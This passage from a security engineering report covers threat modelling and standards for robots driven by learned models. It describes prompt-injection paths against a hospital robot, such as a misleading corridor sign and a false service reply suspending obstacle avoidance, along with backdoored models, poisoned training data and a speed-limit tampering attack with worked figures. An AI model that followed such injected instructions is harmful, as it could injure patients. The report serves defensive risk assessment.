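The owner also can't see some connections. In the robot that Nagaraja and colleagues modelled, the cloud model can query outside services while it is planning. One of those services might return a false note that site policy has suspended obstacle avoidance in one zone. The model could then plan without obstacle avoidance there, and the local server would have no record of the exchange.

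A diagram of the running robot also omits how its model was trained. Nagaraja and colleagues exclude poisoned training data and tampered models from their scope. Liu and colleagues include both in a threat model that covers the robot's lifecycle, from data collection and training through perception, prediction and choice of action to the memories it stores. A backdoor can pass through nearly all of these stages, so the team needs a second diagram showing where the model and its data come from.

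The four layers that Feng and colleagues describe are useful for checking both diagrams. Drivers and low-level buses connect the hardware to the operating system, middleware messages connect the operating system to the algorithms, and network links connect the algorithms to the cloud. If a diagram has no arrow for one of these connections, the team has probably missed something.

### Listing what must not happen

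The medicine robot must not injure anyone, deliver a drug to the wrong patient, block an emergency route, expose patients' data or leave a ward without urgent medicine. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, calls such harms damage scenarios. Its method, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), rates safety, financial, operational and privacy consequences as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Vehicle makers need a risk assessment to get type approval, but the method's scales are concrete enough to use for a hospital robot too.

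A list of harms should describe consequences, but a common mistake is to list attack techniques instead. "Prompt injection" does not belong on the list because its effects can range from a nuisance, such as the robot taking a longer route, to a disaster, such as the robot hitting a patient. Breier and Hou insist that the impact rating be based on the consequence, never on how sophisticated the attack looks.

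For robots that predict the results of their actions, Liu and colleagues add seven properties to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The robot's internal model of the scene should match reality, its predictions should obey physics, and it should correctly identify which actions are feasible and safe. Its movements should follow the safety rules, and it should not rank a dangerous plan above a safe one. It should not be confident when it is wrong, and its owner should be able to trace its memories and feedback to their sources. These properties are harder to test than a password rule, but they cover failures that a conventional list would omit.

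STPA-Sec, the security version of a safety engineering method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, connects harms like these to the machine's commands. Analysts first diagram who or what controls each part of the machine. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, given in the wrong situation, sent too early or too late, or applied for too long or too short a time. They then work out how an attacker could cause each harmful case.

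For the robot, "drive forward" is unsafe whenever the robot is too fast to stop within the scanner's 0.8 metres. Its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres at 1 m/s, so the scanner leaves a good margin. At 2 m/s it needs 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres.

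Suppose an attacker raises the speed limit from 1 to 2 m/s and changes nothing else. The scanner detects a patient at 0.8 metres, as designed. The robot covers 0.4 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 0.4 metres to slow down. It hits the patient at √(2² − 2·2·0.4), or about 1.55 m/s, more than three quarters of its speed before braking. The scanner, the controller and the brakes all worked, and each would pass its own test afterwards, but the design that combined them wrongly assumed that the robot would never go faster than 1 m/s.

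The same formula gives a maximum speed of about 1.43 m/s for 0.8 metres. The designer can use that number to set a limit, which makes it more useful than a general warning about tampering. The calculation assumes that the patient stands still. If the patient is walking towards the robot, the gap closes faster and the limit has to be lower.

### Entry points and attackers

STRIDE is a checklist of threats to consider at each crossing in the diagram. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). For the link between the fleet manager and the robot, the team would ask whether someone could pose as the fleet manager, alter a route, read the delivery list or jam the signal. KISA's *Autonomous Vehicles Security Model* also uses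 STRIDE.

Nagaraja and colleagues found a repudiation problem at every crossing in their robot because no component kept tamper-evident logs. After an accident, investigators could not have told whether the cause was an instruction, the model's plan, a sensor reading or interference on the network.

The checklist can produce a long list of threats without showing which are serious. The misleading sign by the lift also doesn't fit neatly into its categories. Nagaraja and colleagues classify a false scene as spoofing of the environment, but nobody has forged a message or stolen an identity, so a team that associates spoofing with fake logins may overlook the sign.

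The next job is to describe who could use each entry point. Breier and Hou define five attackers by their access to a vehicle, and all five have counterparts in a hospital:

- The owner has unlimited time with the machine. In the hospital, this is the staff who run the robots.
- A workshop has authorised access for hours or days, as a maintenance contractor does.
- An outsider has minutes or hours, like a visitor who finds a robot in a corridor.
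- An analyst buys another unit of the same type and studies it in a laboratory for as long as necessary.
- A remote intruder never touches the machine but can already run code on it.

Teams tend to plan for remote intruders and overlook attackers who obtain a robot and study how it works. If all the manufacturer's robots share a secret key, a second-hand robot from an auction is as useful to such an attacker as one in the hospital, and hospital guards can't stop anyone from examining it.

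For a learned model, the team also has to record what the attacker can see of the model. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE (2020), defines model access as ranging from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where the model collects its data. By that definition, every visitor to the hospital has some access to the robot's model.

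### Tracing the paths

An attack tree starts with one harm and works backwards. Under each step are the steps that could lead to it, joined by "or" if any one of them is enough and by "and" if the attacker needs them all. For the robot, the top of the tree might be "hits a patient". Either the scanner fails to detect the patient, or it detects the patient and the robot cannot stop in time. An attacker could cause the second failure by raising the speed limit, shortening the trigger distance or weakening the brakes. Raising the speed limit works only if the attacker can reach the settings and has a valid login, and the robot has no independent limit on its speed.

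A defender can choose which "and" step to block, since blocking any one of them closes the path. Nagaraja and colleagues' tree for a malicious instruction has three such steps: the instruction gets in, the model returns an unsafe plan, and nothing catches the plan before the robot carries it out. In their design, no component between the user and the robot independently checked whether a plan was safe, so safety depended entirely on the model refusing to produce unsafe plans. They have not yet tested the analysis on a physical robot.

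Attack trees can quickly become large, and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reports a German railway project whose 21 graphs contained more than 900 nodes. A team can reduce the work by looking for what Breier and Hou call dominance. One attack path dominates another if it causes at least the same harms and requires no more time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity or equipment. If an attacker can read a robot's key through an open service port, the hospital has little reason to pay a laboratory to test whether the key also leaks through the chip's power consumption. The hospital should have the port closed and then reassess the remaining paths, because measuring power consumption may now be the easiest one.

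Catalogues help with attack paths that nobody in the room has thought of. MITRE's ATT&CK for ICS covers attacks on industrial control systems and groups techniques under 12 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the current version dates from 13 October 2026 and added attack campaigns against US water utilities and industrial techniques.

A catalogue is a poor substitute for analysis, however. CISA's *Inhibit Response Function (TA0107)* defines this ATT&CK tactic as techniques that hinder the safeguards meant to prevent deaths and damage. A team that used the tactic to look for attacks on the robot's emergency stop would miss the raised speed limit, because it leaves the emergency stop working. That attack path fits better under the Impair Process Control tactic, but only someone who has calculated the stopping distance would know that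 it is dangerous. Nagaraja and colleagues also note that the OWASP list of language-model risks, ATLAS and ATT&CK's catalogue for office networks each describe one layer of a robot, and that none fully covers attacks that pass between layers.

### Rating three paths

TARA combines the impact of a harm with the feasibility of the attack. The standard gives three example approaches to rating feasibility. In the most detailed one, the team scores five factors and adds up the points.

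| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

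Up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. A second table turns feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5. Both tables are examples in the standard, and an organisation can use its own.

| Feasibility | Severe impact | Major impact | Moderate impact | Negligible impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
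| Low | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Very low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here are three of the robot's paths, with points in the order of the factors above.

| Path | Points | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised speed limit | 1 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 11 | High | Severe | 5 |
| Compromised fleet manager | 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 17 | Medium | Severe | 4 |
| Misleading sign | 4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 14 | Medium | Moderate | 2 |

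The attacker who raises the speed limit is a contractor, or someone using a contractor's password. This person needs a few days, ordinary technical skill, the service manual, a laptop and some time on the robots' network. The severe impact rating assumes that a frail patient could die after a fall, but the real risk depends on the robot's weight and shape. If the team rated the impact as major instead, the risk would be 4.

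The fleet manager is harder to break into, because the attacker has to get through the manufacturer's maintenance connection. The harm could be greater, since one intruder could change the delivery lists and speed limits of all twelve robots. But "severe" is the highest rating, so the table gives no extra weight to harm across a fleet.

The corridor is public, so an attacker can easily put up a sign, but designing one that works reliably takes expertise and some knowledge of the robot's instructions. The attack ranks last because two non-AI parts limit the harm. The scanner still stops the robot in time at 1 m/s, and the drawer still opens only with a badge. The sign can do little more than send the robot to the wrong place and delay a delivery. Without an independent scanner, the same sign could cause a collision, which would make the impact severe and double the risk score to 4.

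Small judgements can change these results. If the manufacturer treated its service manual as confidential, the speed-limit path would gain four points, its feasibility would fall to medium and its risk to 4. An attack that takes up to one month gets 4 points for time, while one that takes between one and six months gets 17, so estimating three weeks instead of five can change the rating.

TARA has no factor for how often an attack works, which matters for learned models. Suppose a sign deceives the robot on one pass in 20. If the passes were independent, the sign would have about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of working at least once in 50 passes. In practice the passes would resemble one another, so the sign might work nearly every time or never. A team should therefore record how many attempts the attacker gets and whether a failed attempt would alert anyone.

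The standard's other two approaches to feasibility are quicker but worse for machines that people can touch. One is based only on the attacker's route and rates every path that needs physical access as very low. The other uses the exploitability part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), 8.22 × V × C × P × U, where V is the attack vector, C is complexity, P is privileges required and U is user interaction. Breier and Hou show that a path needing physical access can score at most 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Under either approach, an open service port that exposes the whole fleet's key would get the same rating as a key inside a well-tested security chip.

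Scores for language models can be even weaker. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores attacks using the CVSS ratings of known vulnerabilities, and when none matches, it adapts the rating of a similar one. The paper records the reasons for each choice, and a team that borrows ratings this way should do at least that.

### Deciding what to treat

Under the standard, the team can avoid a risk by removing its source, reduce it with a safeguard, share it through a contract or insurance, or retain it. Insurance may pay for a patient's injury but does not prevent it, so the hospital should not rely on sharing the risk for the first two paths.

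The threat model shows that something the navigation software cannot change must keep the robot below 1.43 m/s. At 1.4 m/s the robot stops in 0.77 metres. With this limit in place, an attack through the fleet manager can no longer cause the collision, but it can still alter the delivery lists, so the team has to rate that path again. The hospital can retain the risk from the sign if it records why. The decision depends on the scanner and the badge lock, and a manager who later replaces either one needs to know that.

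Removing an asset can be cheaper than proving it safe. Breier and Hou analyzed a vehicle gateway in which every car of one type shared a diagnostic secret. Proving that the secret could withstand two kinds of hardware attack would have taken two laboratory evaluations. They chose certificates instead, which left no shared secret in the car to steal.

### Which method to use

These methods do different jobs, and a team working on a robot near people will usually need more than one.

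| Method | Most useful for | What it misses in a machine with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Checking every crossing early in the design | How serious a threat is; genuine images of deceptive objects |
| Attack tree | One serious harm with several causes | Routes nobody thought of; how reliably the model falls for a trick |
| TARA | Ranking many paths on a scale that suppliers can share | Success rates; harm that spreads across a fleet |
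| STPA-Sec | Harm from parts that all work as designed | Which inputs will mislead the model; any ranking of risks |
| ATT&CK for ICS | Known attacks on controllers and their networks | Deception through what the model perceives |
| ATLAS | Known attacks on models and their data | Whether a wrong output becomes a dangerous movement |

A hospital with limited time would do best to start with STPA-Sec on the few commands that can hurt someone, then use STRIDE on the crossings that lead to those commands. It can leave TARA until there are enough attack paths to need ranking.

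### Do the ratings last?

A feasibility rating estimates how much effort an attack takes, and AI is reducing that effort, as the hacking tool in the previous section illustrates. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's national science agency, lists lower barriers to expertise and faster attacks among the ways AI changes the risk to infrastructure. According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team needs two to five weeks to write one TARA report, so arguably the ratings may be out of date by the time the report is signed.

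The objection applies to every low or very low feasibility rating in a TARA, because each depends on points for time, expertise and product knowledge, which AI is reducing. If AI reduced those points to zero, the other two factors, opportunity and equipment, would add up to at most 19 points, so no path could score below medium feasibility.

Feasibility ratings were unstable even without AI. Breier and Hou scored one hardware attack, an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts a software check, for different attackers. Someone attempting it for the first time scored 27 points, or very low feasibility. Someone repeating a published attack scored 11 points with their own unit, 15 in a workshop and 21 as an outsider. The same attack received all four feasibility ratings, from very low to high, and its risk value for a major impact ranged from 1 to 4.

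They reply that a team should assume someone has already published the attack method, and should rate the person who copies it rather than the first attacker. The team should also give no credit for a component's resistance until there is evidence of it, and a supplier's description of its countermeasures is not enough. Smartcard evaluators already score finding an attack separately from repeating it. The scale in *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), from GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips, gives at most 6 points for the time needed to find an attack and up to 10 for the time needed to repeat it.

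For the medicine robot, someone copying the attack might need a week and ordinary skill to break into the fleet manager, which lowers that path's score to 11 points and raises its risk to 5. A visitor who downloads a ready-made sign needs almost nothing, so the sign's risk rises from 2 to 3. The risk from the raised speed limit stays at 5. The sign still ranks last because the ranking now depends on impact, and AI tools do not change how far a robot travels before it stops.

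Rating every path for an attacker who copies a known attack can leave most paths rated highly feasible, and the ratings then no longer help a team choose between them. Breier and Hou limit this problem by requiring no evidence where the harm is negligible, and test results only where the attack spreads beyond one unit, defeats a control that others depend on, or resembles a published attack. They could check this rule against only ten attacks, all of them successful, so they cannot tell how often it would require unnecessary tests. They also have not measured whether different analysts would reach the same ratings.

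It is also unclear how much AI will change the feasibility of attacks. The experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) moderately agreed that less capable AI gives attackers real but limited gains. They disagreed about what would limit attackers using the most capable systems, though some cited the risk of detection and the need for people to check the AI's work. An attacker who wants to hurt a patient must still reach the robots' network or the corridor.

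AI can speed up the defenders' work too. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes DefenseWeaver, a tool that uses language models to score the five factors and the impact. Repeating an assessment then takes much less work, although someone still has to check the result.

A team can also set a target for attack feasibility instead of relying on a single estimate. ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a planned companion to ISO/SAE 21434, introduces "targeted attack feasibility", which GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) defines as the rating expected once the safeguards are in place. The German standards body DIN still listed the document as a draft in July 2026 (*ISO/SAE DPAS 8475*, 2026). If the target is "low" and a newly published attack raises the rating above it, the team knows at once that the safeguards are no longer sufficient.

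Whichever scale it uses, the team should list the events that would make it review a rating. Breier and Hou name a change in the design or in the likely attackers, a new secret or security decision in the machine, and a published attack on a similar component. A hospital should add any update to the robot's model and any change to the scanner, the brakes or the speed limit. A new floor covering could also matter. If it halved the robot's deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot would need 0.7 metres to stop from its normal speed, and the 0.8-metre trigger would leave almost no margin.

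## Requirements for factory robots and infrastructure

A factory uses a threat model to identify which attacks it has to stop. It can then use IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial control system security, to decide how strong its defences should be and which company has to provide them. The current safety standard for industrial robots and Japan's guideline for chip plants both draw on IEC 62443.

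### Zones, conduits and levels

IEC 62443 divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and connects them through controlled links called conduits. This limits the damage from a break-in, because an intruder on an office computer still has to get through a conduit to reach a robot. A team that has drawn a data flow diagram can use the diagram's trust boundaries as a first draft of the zones.

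Each zone gets a target level from 1 to 4, according to the attacker it has to resist. *OT Security Guidelines for Semiconductor Device Factories* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, summarises the four levels.

| Level | Violation to resist | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | General | Low |
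| 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

The levels describe the attacker and leave out the consequences. A careless contractor can injure someone as badly as an intelligence service can, so the team has to consider possible injuries separately when it chooses a target level.

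"Level 2" can also mean three different things. The target level is what the zone needs, the capability level is what a product can provide when configured properly, and the achieved level is what the installed system provides. Suppliers' brochures normally give the capability level, which can be higher than the level the plant achieves.

The family has separate parts for the companies involved. These are the ones a robot buyer is most likely to meet:

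| Part | Main user | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Plant owner | Running a security programme |
| 2-4 | Integrator or maintenance firm | Installing and servicing systems securely |
| 3-2 | System designer | Assessing risk, drawing zones, setting target levels |
| 3-3 | Integrator | Technical requirements for the whole system |
| 4-1 | Product developer | Secure development process |
| 4-2 | Product developer | Technical requirements for components |

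A certificate for part 4-1 covers how a supplier develops products, and one for part 4-2 covers the features of a component such as a robot controller. Neither certificate shows that the factory has switched those features on.

### A target for a small robot cell

Suppose a factory has one robot arm that picks mixed metal parts from a bin. A learned model on a vision computer chooses each grip. A laser scanner and a safety controller, which use no AI, stop the arm when a worker comes close. The integrator can log in remotely.

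The designer puts the scanner and safety controller in one zone, the robot controller and vision computer in a second, and the plant's production server in a third. The safety equipment has its own zone so that an intruder on the vision computer cannot change the scanner's settings. Remote maintenance traffic enters through a single conduit with a firewall.

IEC 62443 groups its technical requirements under seven headings, and a zone can have a different target security level for each. The most likely attacker here is a former employee of the integrator with ordinary computer skills, so the designer chooses level 2 for most headings in the control zone. System integrity gets level 3 because a forged command could swing the arm at someone. Confidentiality gets level 1 because pictures of metal parts are worth little to a thief. The values in this table are invented.

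| Heading | Target | Capability | Achieved | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | 2 | 2 | 1 | Technicians share one login |
| Use control | 2 | 2 | 2 | Each role has its own permissions |
| System integrity | 3 | 2 | 2 | Controller cannot check messages cryptographically |
| Data confidentiality | 1 | 2 | 1 | Basic protection is enough |
| Restricted data flow | 2 | 2 | 1 | Firewall allows whatever nobody has blocked |
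| Timely response to events | 2 | 2 | 1 | Logs exist, but nobody monitors them |
| Resource availability | 2 | 2 | 2 | Staff have tested the backups |

The cell misses four of its targets. The factory can fix three of them with equipment it already owns, by giving each technician a login, changing the firewall's default rule and monitoring the logs. The fourth, integrity, is harder to fix because the controller lacks the necessary feature. The factory can replace the controller or compensate for the weakness, for instance by running a dedicated cable to the vision computer inside a locked cabinet.

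### Japan's guideline for chip plants

METI's October 2025 guideline applies these ideas to chip plants. The ministry already had a general guideline for assembly factories, but chip plants are larger and contain many production tools that run on ordinary operating systems. The new guideline therefore uses its own model plant, lists threats and vulnerabilities for each area, and links to countermeasures in a NIST profile for chip makers.

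The model plant follows the Purdue model, a common way of arranging industrial networks in levels. Sensors, actuators and production tools are at levels 0 to 2, systems that manage production are at level 3, and office systems are at levels 4 and 5. A buffer network between levels 3 and 4 controls traffic between the factory and the office.

METI calls for measures equivalent to level 4 because it assumes the strongest attackers, state-backed groups that keep attacking regardless of cost. It justifies this by the importance of chips to national security, a reason that would not apply to a garden furniture maker using the same robot arm.

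The METI guideline's priorities also differ from a robot maker's. Of the five goals in the NIST profile, it concentrates on production, confidential information and product quality, and gives less attention to environmental and human safety. One of METI's main concerns is that an attack could stop production long enough to run down the stocks a plant keeps between stages. A team using the guideline for a robot that works beside people would need to add an analysis of possible injuries.

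### What ISO 10218 adds for robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity to the main safety standard for industrial robots. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an Analog Devices engineer who worked on the revision explains that the standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment. The standard refers to IEC TS 63074 for the assessment method. That specification covers security threats to machines' safety functions and in turn relies on IEC 62443. The engineer would have liked more emphasis on compliance with IEC 62443.

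The new cybersecurity material is short. The clause in Part 2, which covers robot cells, takes up less than a page, according to the contents list published by ISO (2025). ANSI, the US standards institute, says the additions to Part 1 apply only as far as cybersecurity affects robot safety, so they aren't meant to address theft of production data. The US version includes cybersecurity guidance in safety planning, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). ISO is preparing a more detailed guide to using Part 2, but still listed it as a draft in 2026.

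According to Spielman's *Ensuring Safety and Compliance in Robotics Engineering*, Carole Franklin, who directs robotics standards at the US trade association A3, wants companies to "just pause a minute" and apply good security practice when they are rushing to connect robots.

Some of the standard's other changes affect security. For example, the 2011 edition required redundant safety functions by default, while the new edition also accepts a design without redundancy if its rate of dangerous failures is within a limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in about 258 years of continuous operation. Like any such rate, this covers only chance failures, not attacks.

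The standard also covers safety messages on networks for the first time. It mainly uses the "black channel" approach, in which the devices at each end check every safety message instead of relying on the network between them. These checks detect accidental errors, but they generally can't stop an attacker who knows the format from forging a message that passes. The network therefore still needs the protections in IEC 62443.

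The standard does not cover the hospital's medicine robot. ISO (2025) excludes healthcare robots, medical robots and service robots in places open to the public from Part 1. A supplier could still use the standard's methods, but it could not use a certificate for an industrial arm as evidence about a robot on a ward.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

ISO 10218 is voluntary, whereas the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will be binding on manufacturers from 20 January 2027. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and also applies outside factories.

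Its section on "protection against corruption" covers both accidents and attacks. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the machine's compliance with legal safety requirements depends on, and protect them adequately. The machine must be able to list the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any change to that software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not.

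Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. The wording doesn't set a security level, but it would be hard to call an attack unforeseeable after researchers had published it for a similar robot.

The regulation covers machines that learn. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The risk assessment must also include hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.

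The record-keeping periods are short for equipment that may run for 15 years. The log of interventions and safety software versions covers five years after each upload, but data on software-based safety systems' decisions must be kept for only one year. If a backdoor caused an accident 18 months after it first affected the machine, investigators might know which software was installed but have no record of its early decisions.

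Under the regulation, safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour must go through a stricter assessment involving an outside body. The model that chooses grips in the robot cell would not need this assessment, because its job isn't to prevent injury. The laser scanner is on a different list, which includes ordinary devices for detecting people. If the factory's supplier replaced the scanner with cameras and a learned model, the stricter assessment could apply.

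Whether it applies may depend on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the definitions in the annex on safety requirements do not include. A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. A manufacturer that freezes the model before sale could argue that the model's behaviour no longer evolves, but an assessor could reply that the behaviour still came from machine learning. The manufacturer should settle this with the assessor before designing the product.

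### How the 2026 simplification changed the AI rules

Until July 2026, manufacturers of machinery with high-risk AI expected to comply with both the Machinery Regulation and the EU AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex that covers products governed mainly by sector law. Only a few articles of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. According to the French occupational-safety organisation EUROGIP, manufacturers should in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

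The change moves the AI Act's high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead of abolishing them. The European Commission has to add corresponding requirements to that regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards exist for those requirements, a manufacturer can rely on the standards for the AI Act.

For about 18 months from January 2027, manufacturers will therefore have to follow the Machinery Regulation's rules on corruption and learning, but may not have to meet the additional AI requirements. This gap would exist even if the Omnibus hadn't moved machinery, because it also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products to August 2028. A company designing a robot now will still be selling it when the new requirements arrive, so it would be unwise to put off work on data quality, human oversight and robustness until then.

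The Omnibus also clarified that AI that only improves convenience or performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The grip-choosing model is probably not a safety component as long as the scanner works independently of it. Without the scanner, the model would probably be one, because a wrong movement could injure a worker.

### Joint guidance on AI in operational technology

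AI guidance for owners of waterworks and power plants is less binding. The document from CISA, Australia's cyber agency and their partners sets out four principles that describe what a careful operator would do. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) notes that hospitals can also use it for AI in energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems.

The first principle is to understand AI. An operator should agree on who is responsible for what with the AI's manufacturer, the equipment supplier and the integrator. Staff need training because people who rely on AI can lose the skill to run a plant manually. Staff should also be able to check an AI's output against another source, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses.

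The second is to consider whether AI belongs in the process at all. CISA gives the invented example of a company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before approving the system, the company sets measurable goals, including 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. It also requires that data collection use no more than 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth and that false alarms be rare.

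Under this principle, buyers should also require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products and where the models run, report signs that the AI can give bad advice, and let the operator switch AI features off. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI rather than give the AI a standing connection into the control network.

The third principle covers governance and testing. Operators should assess AI within their existing security processes and include AI-specific attacks from catalogues such as ATLAS. Testing starts with simple simulations and moves to realistic equipment outside production. The system should enter the live plant only after these tests, with set thresholds for returning to non-AI control.

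The fourth principle covers oversight and failure. The agencies write that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." An operator should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, log inputs and outputs, and give the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can distinguish its actions from a person's. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

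CISA's guidance fits a waterworks better than a modern robot. It places predictive models at Purdue levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they might analyse exported data. In a robot with a vision-language-action model, however, the model that processes language also directly controls the motors. The advice to keep language models away from safety decisions still applies, but following it requires a separate safety function on the robot.

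### Which clauses fit a learned controller

Much of this material applies unchanged to learned controllers, because they run on computers that attackers can break into in the usual ways. Clauses that assume someone can specify correct behaviour in advance are harder to apply.

| Requirement | Does it fit a learned controller? |
|---|---|
| Individual logins, separate networks and firewalls (IEC 62443-3-3) | Yes |
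| Protection of safety-critical software and data (Machinery Regulation) | Yes, provided the manufacturer includes the model file where safety depends on it |
| Checking the format and content of inputs (IEC 62443-3-3) | Partly; a deceptive sign is still a valid camera image |
| Moving outputs to a preset state when an attack prevents normal operation (IEC 62443-3-3) | Yes, if conventional equipment can do it and something detects the problem |
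| Testing a product against its security requirements (IEC 62443-4-1) | Partly; nobody can list every scene the model should handle |
| Dangerous failures per hour (ISO 10218) | Only for chance hardware failures |
| Staying within a defined task and movement space (Machinery Regulation) | Space is easy to define, but a task often is not |
| Thresholds for safe behaviour (CISA) | Yes for single readings, less well for sequences of actions |

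Protecting the model file does not remove a backdoor that was in it when the supplier signed it. The Machinery Regulation's duty to protect critical data could arguably extend to training data, but the clause does not mention it.

Thresholds can fail even when every reading is accurate. Suppose a waterworks allows outflow to exceed inflow by up to 100 cubic metres an hour, which is normal during the morning peak in demand. An attacker who manipulates the learned demand model could keep the difference just below that limit all day. A reservoir holding 2,000 cubic metres would be empty in a little over 20 hours, and no flow reading would have triggered an alarm. A separate float switch triggered by low water would catch the problem without relying on AI.

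### Whether existing standards are enough

The float switch supports the view that operators mainly need to apply the standards they already have. CISA advises them to integrate AI in the same way as any new OT system and notes that access control, auditing and encryption still apply. The attacks on real robots also support this view. New rules on AI would have done little to protect the owner of a lawnmower that gives anyone on the local network full control without a password. Such a lawnmower would fail even level 1 of IEC 62443, which requires a system to identify and authenticate its human users.

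If a conventional safety function can prevent the worst harm whatever the model does, the safety assessor doesn't need to predict the model's behaviour. The assessor can instead examine the scanner, the brakes and the settings that connect them, using methods that engineers have refined over decades.

By contrast, Feng and colleagues argue that assessing cybersecurity and functional safety separately can overlook risks from interactions among software, sensors and actuators. They describe standards such as ISO 10218 and IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, as part of a tradition that deals with random hardware failures and systematic software faults. For example, a security assessor might approve the cell's network and a safety assessor might approve its scanner, without either checking whether a misleading label could make the arm throw a part beyond the scanner's range.

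ISO 10218's new risk assessment narrows that gap by requiring robot designers to consider attacks on safety functions, but it does not explain how to measure a learned model's resistance to deception. Audits are also a problem because, according to CISA, AI decisions can be difficult to trace, and it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI are adequate for OT.

Existing standards are easier to defend for the robot cell as designed, with its independent scanner, than for a cell where a learned model has to detect people. With the scanner in place, a deceived model should mostly damage parts and delay production, provided the designer has also dealt with thrown objects. If the model has to detect people, the same deception could remove their protection, and the factory could not use IEC 62443 or a failure rate per hour to estimate how likely that is.

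## Requirements for vehicles and medical devices

Carmakers and medical device manufacturers often have to show an authority that a product is secure before they sell it. In Europe and other places that apply UN vehicle rules, an authority audits the carmaker and then approves each type of vehicle. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a file of security evidence for each connected medical device. Both systems deal mostly with conventional software, and a robot that carries medicines through a hospital may fall outside both.

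### Approving a vehicle

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, is the current text of the main vehicle cybersecurity rule. It covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle security company VicOne, the rule has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The United States does not apply it.

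The carmaker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and treat risks. These processes must cover development, production and the period after production ends, until no vehicle of that type is still in use. The carmaker has to show how it assesses risks, tests vehicles, manages suppliers, monitors vehicles for attacks and deals with vulnerabilities within a "reasonable timeframe". The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner.

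The carmaker then applies for approval of a vehicle type. It submits a risk assessment, a description of the safeguards, its test results and an account of how it handled risks from suppliers. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, checks these documents and tests a vehicle to see whether it has the safeguards described. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) has separate application forms and report templates for the company audit and the vehicle tests.

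The authority tests only a sample of the safeguards and concentrates on risks that the carmaker's assessment rated as high. It is less likely to test for a risk that the carmaker has underrated, so a good assessor will also question the low ratings.

At least once a year after approval, the carmaker must report what its monitoring found and confirm that the safeguards still work. It must also notify the authority of any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity. If the company's certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the vehicle approvals that depend on it are at risk.

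### Attacks in the UN annex

An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats under seven headings, including back-end servers, communication channels and update procedures. The authority must refuse approval if the carmaker has not considered every threat on the list. The annex also gives safeguards for each threat. This table matches some of the attacks on physical AI with the closest entries in the annex.

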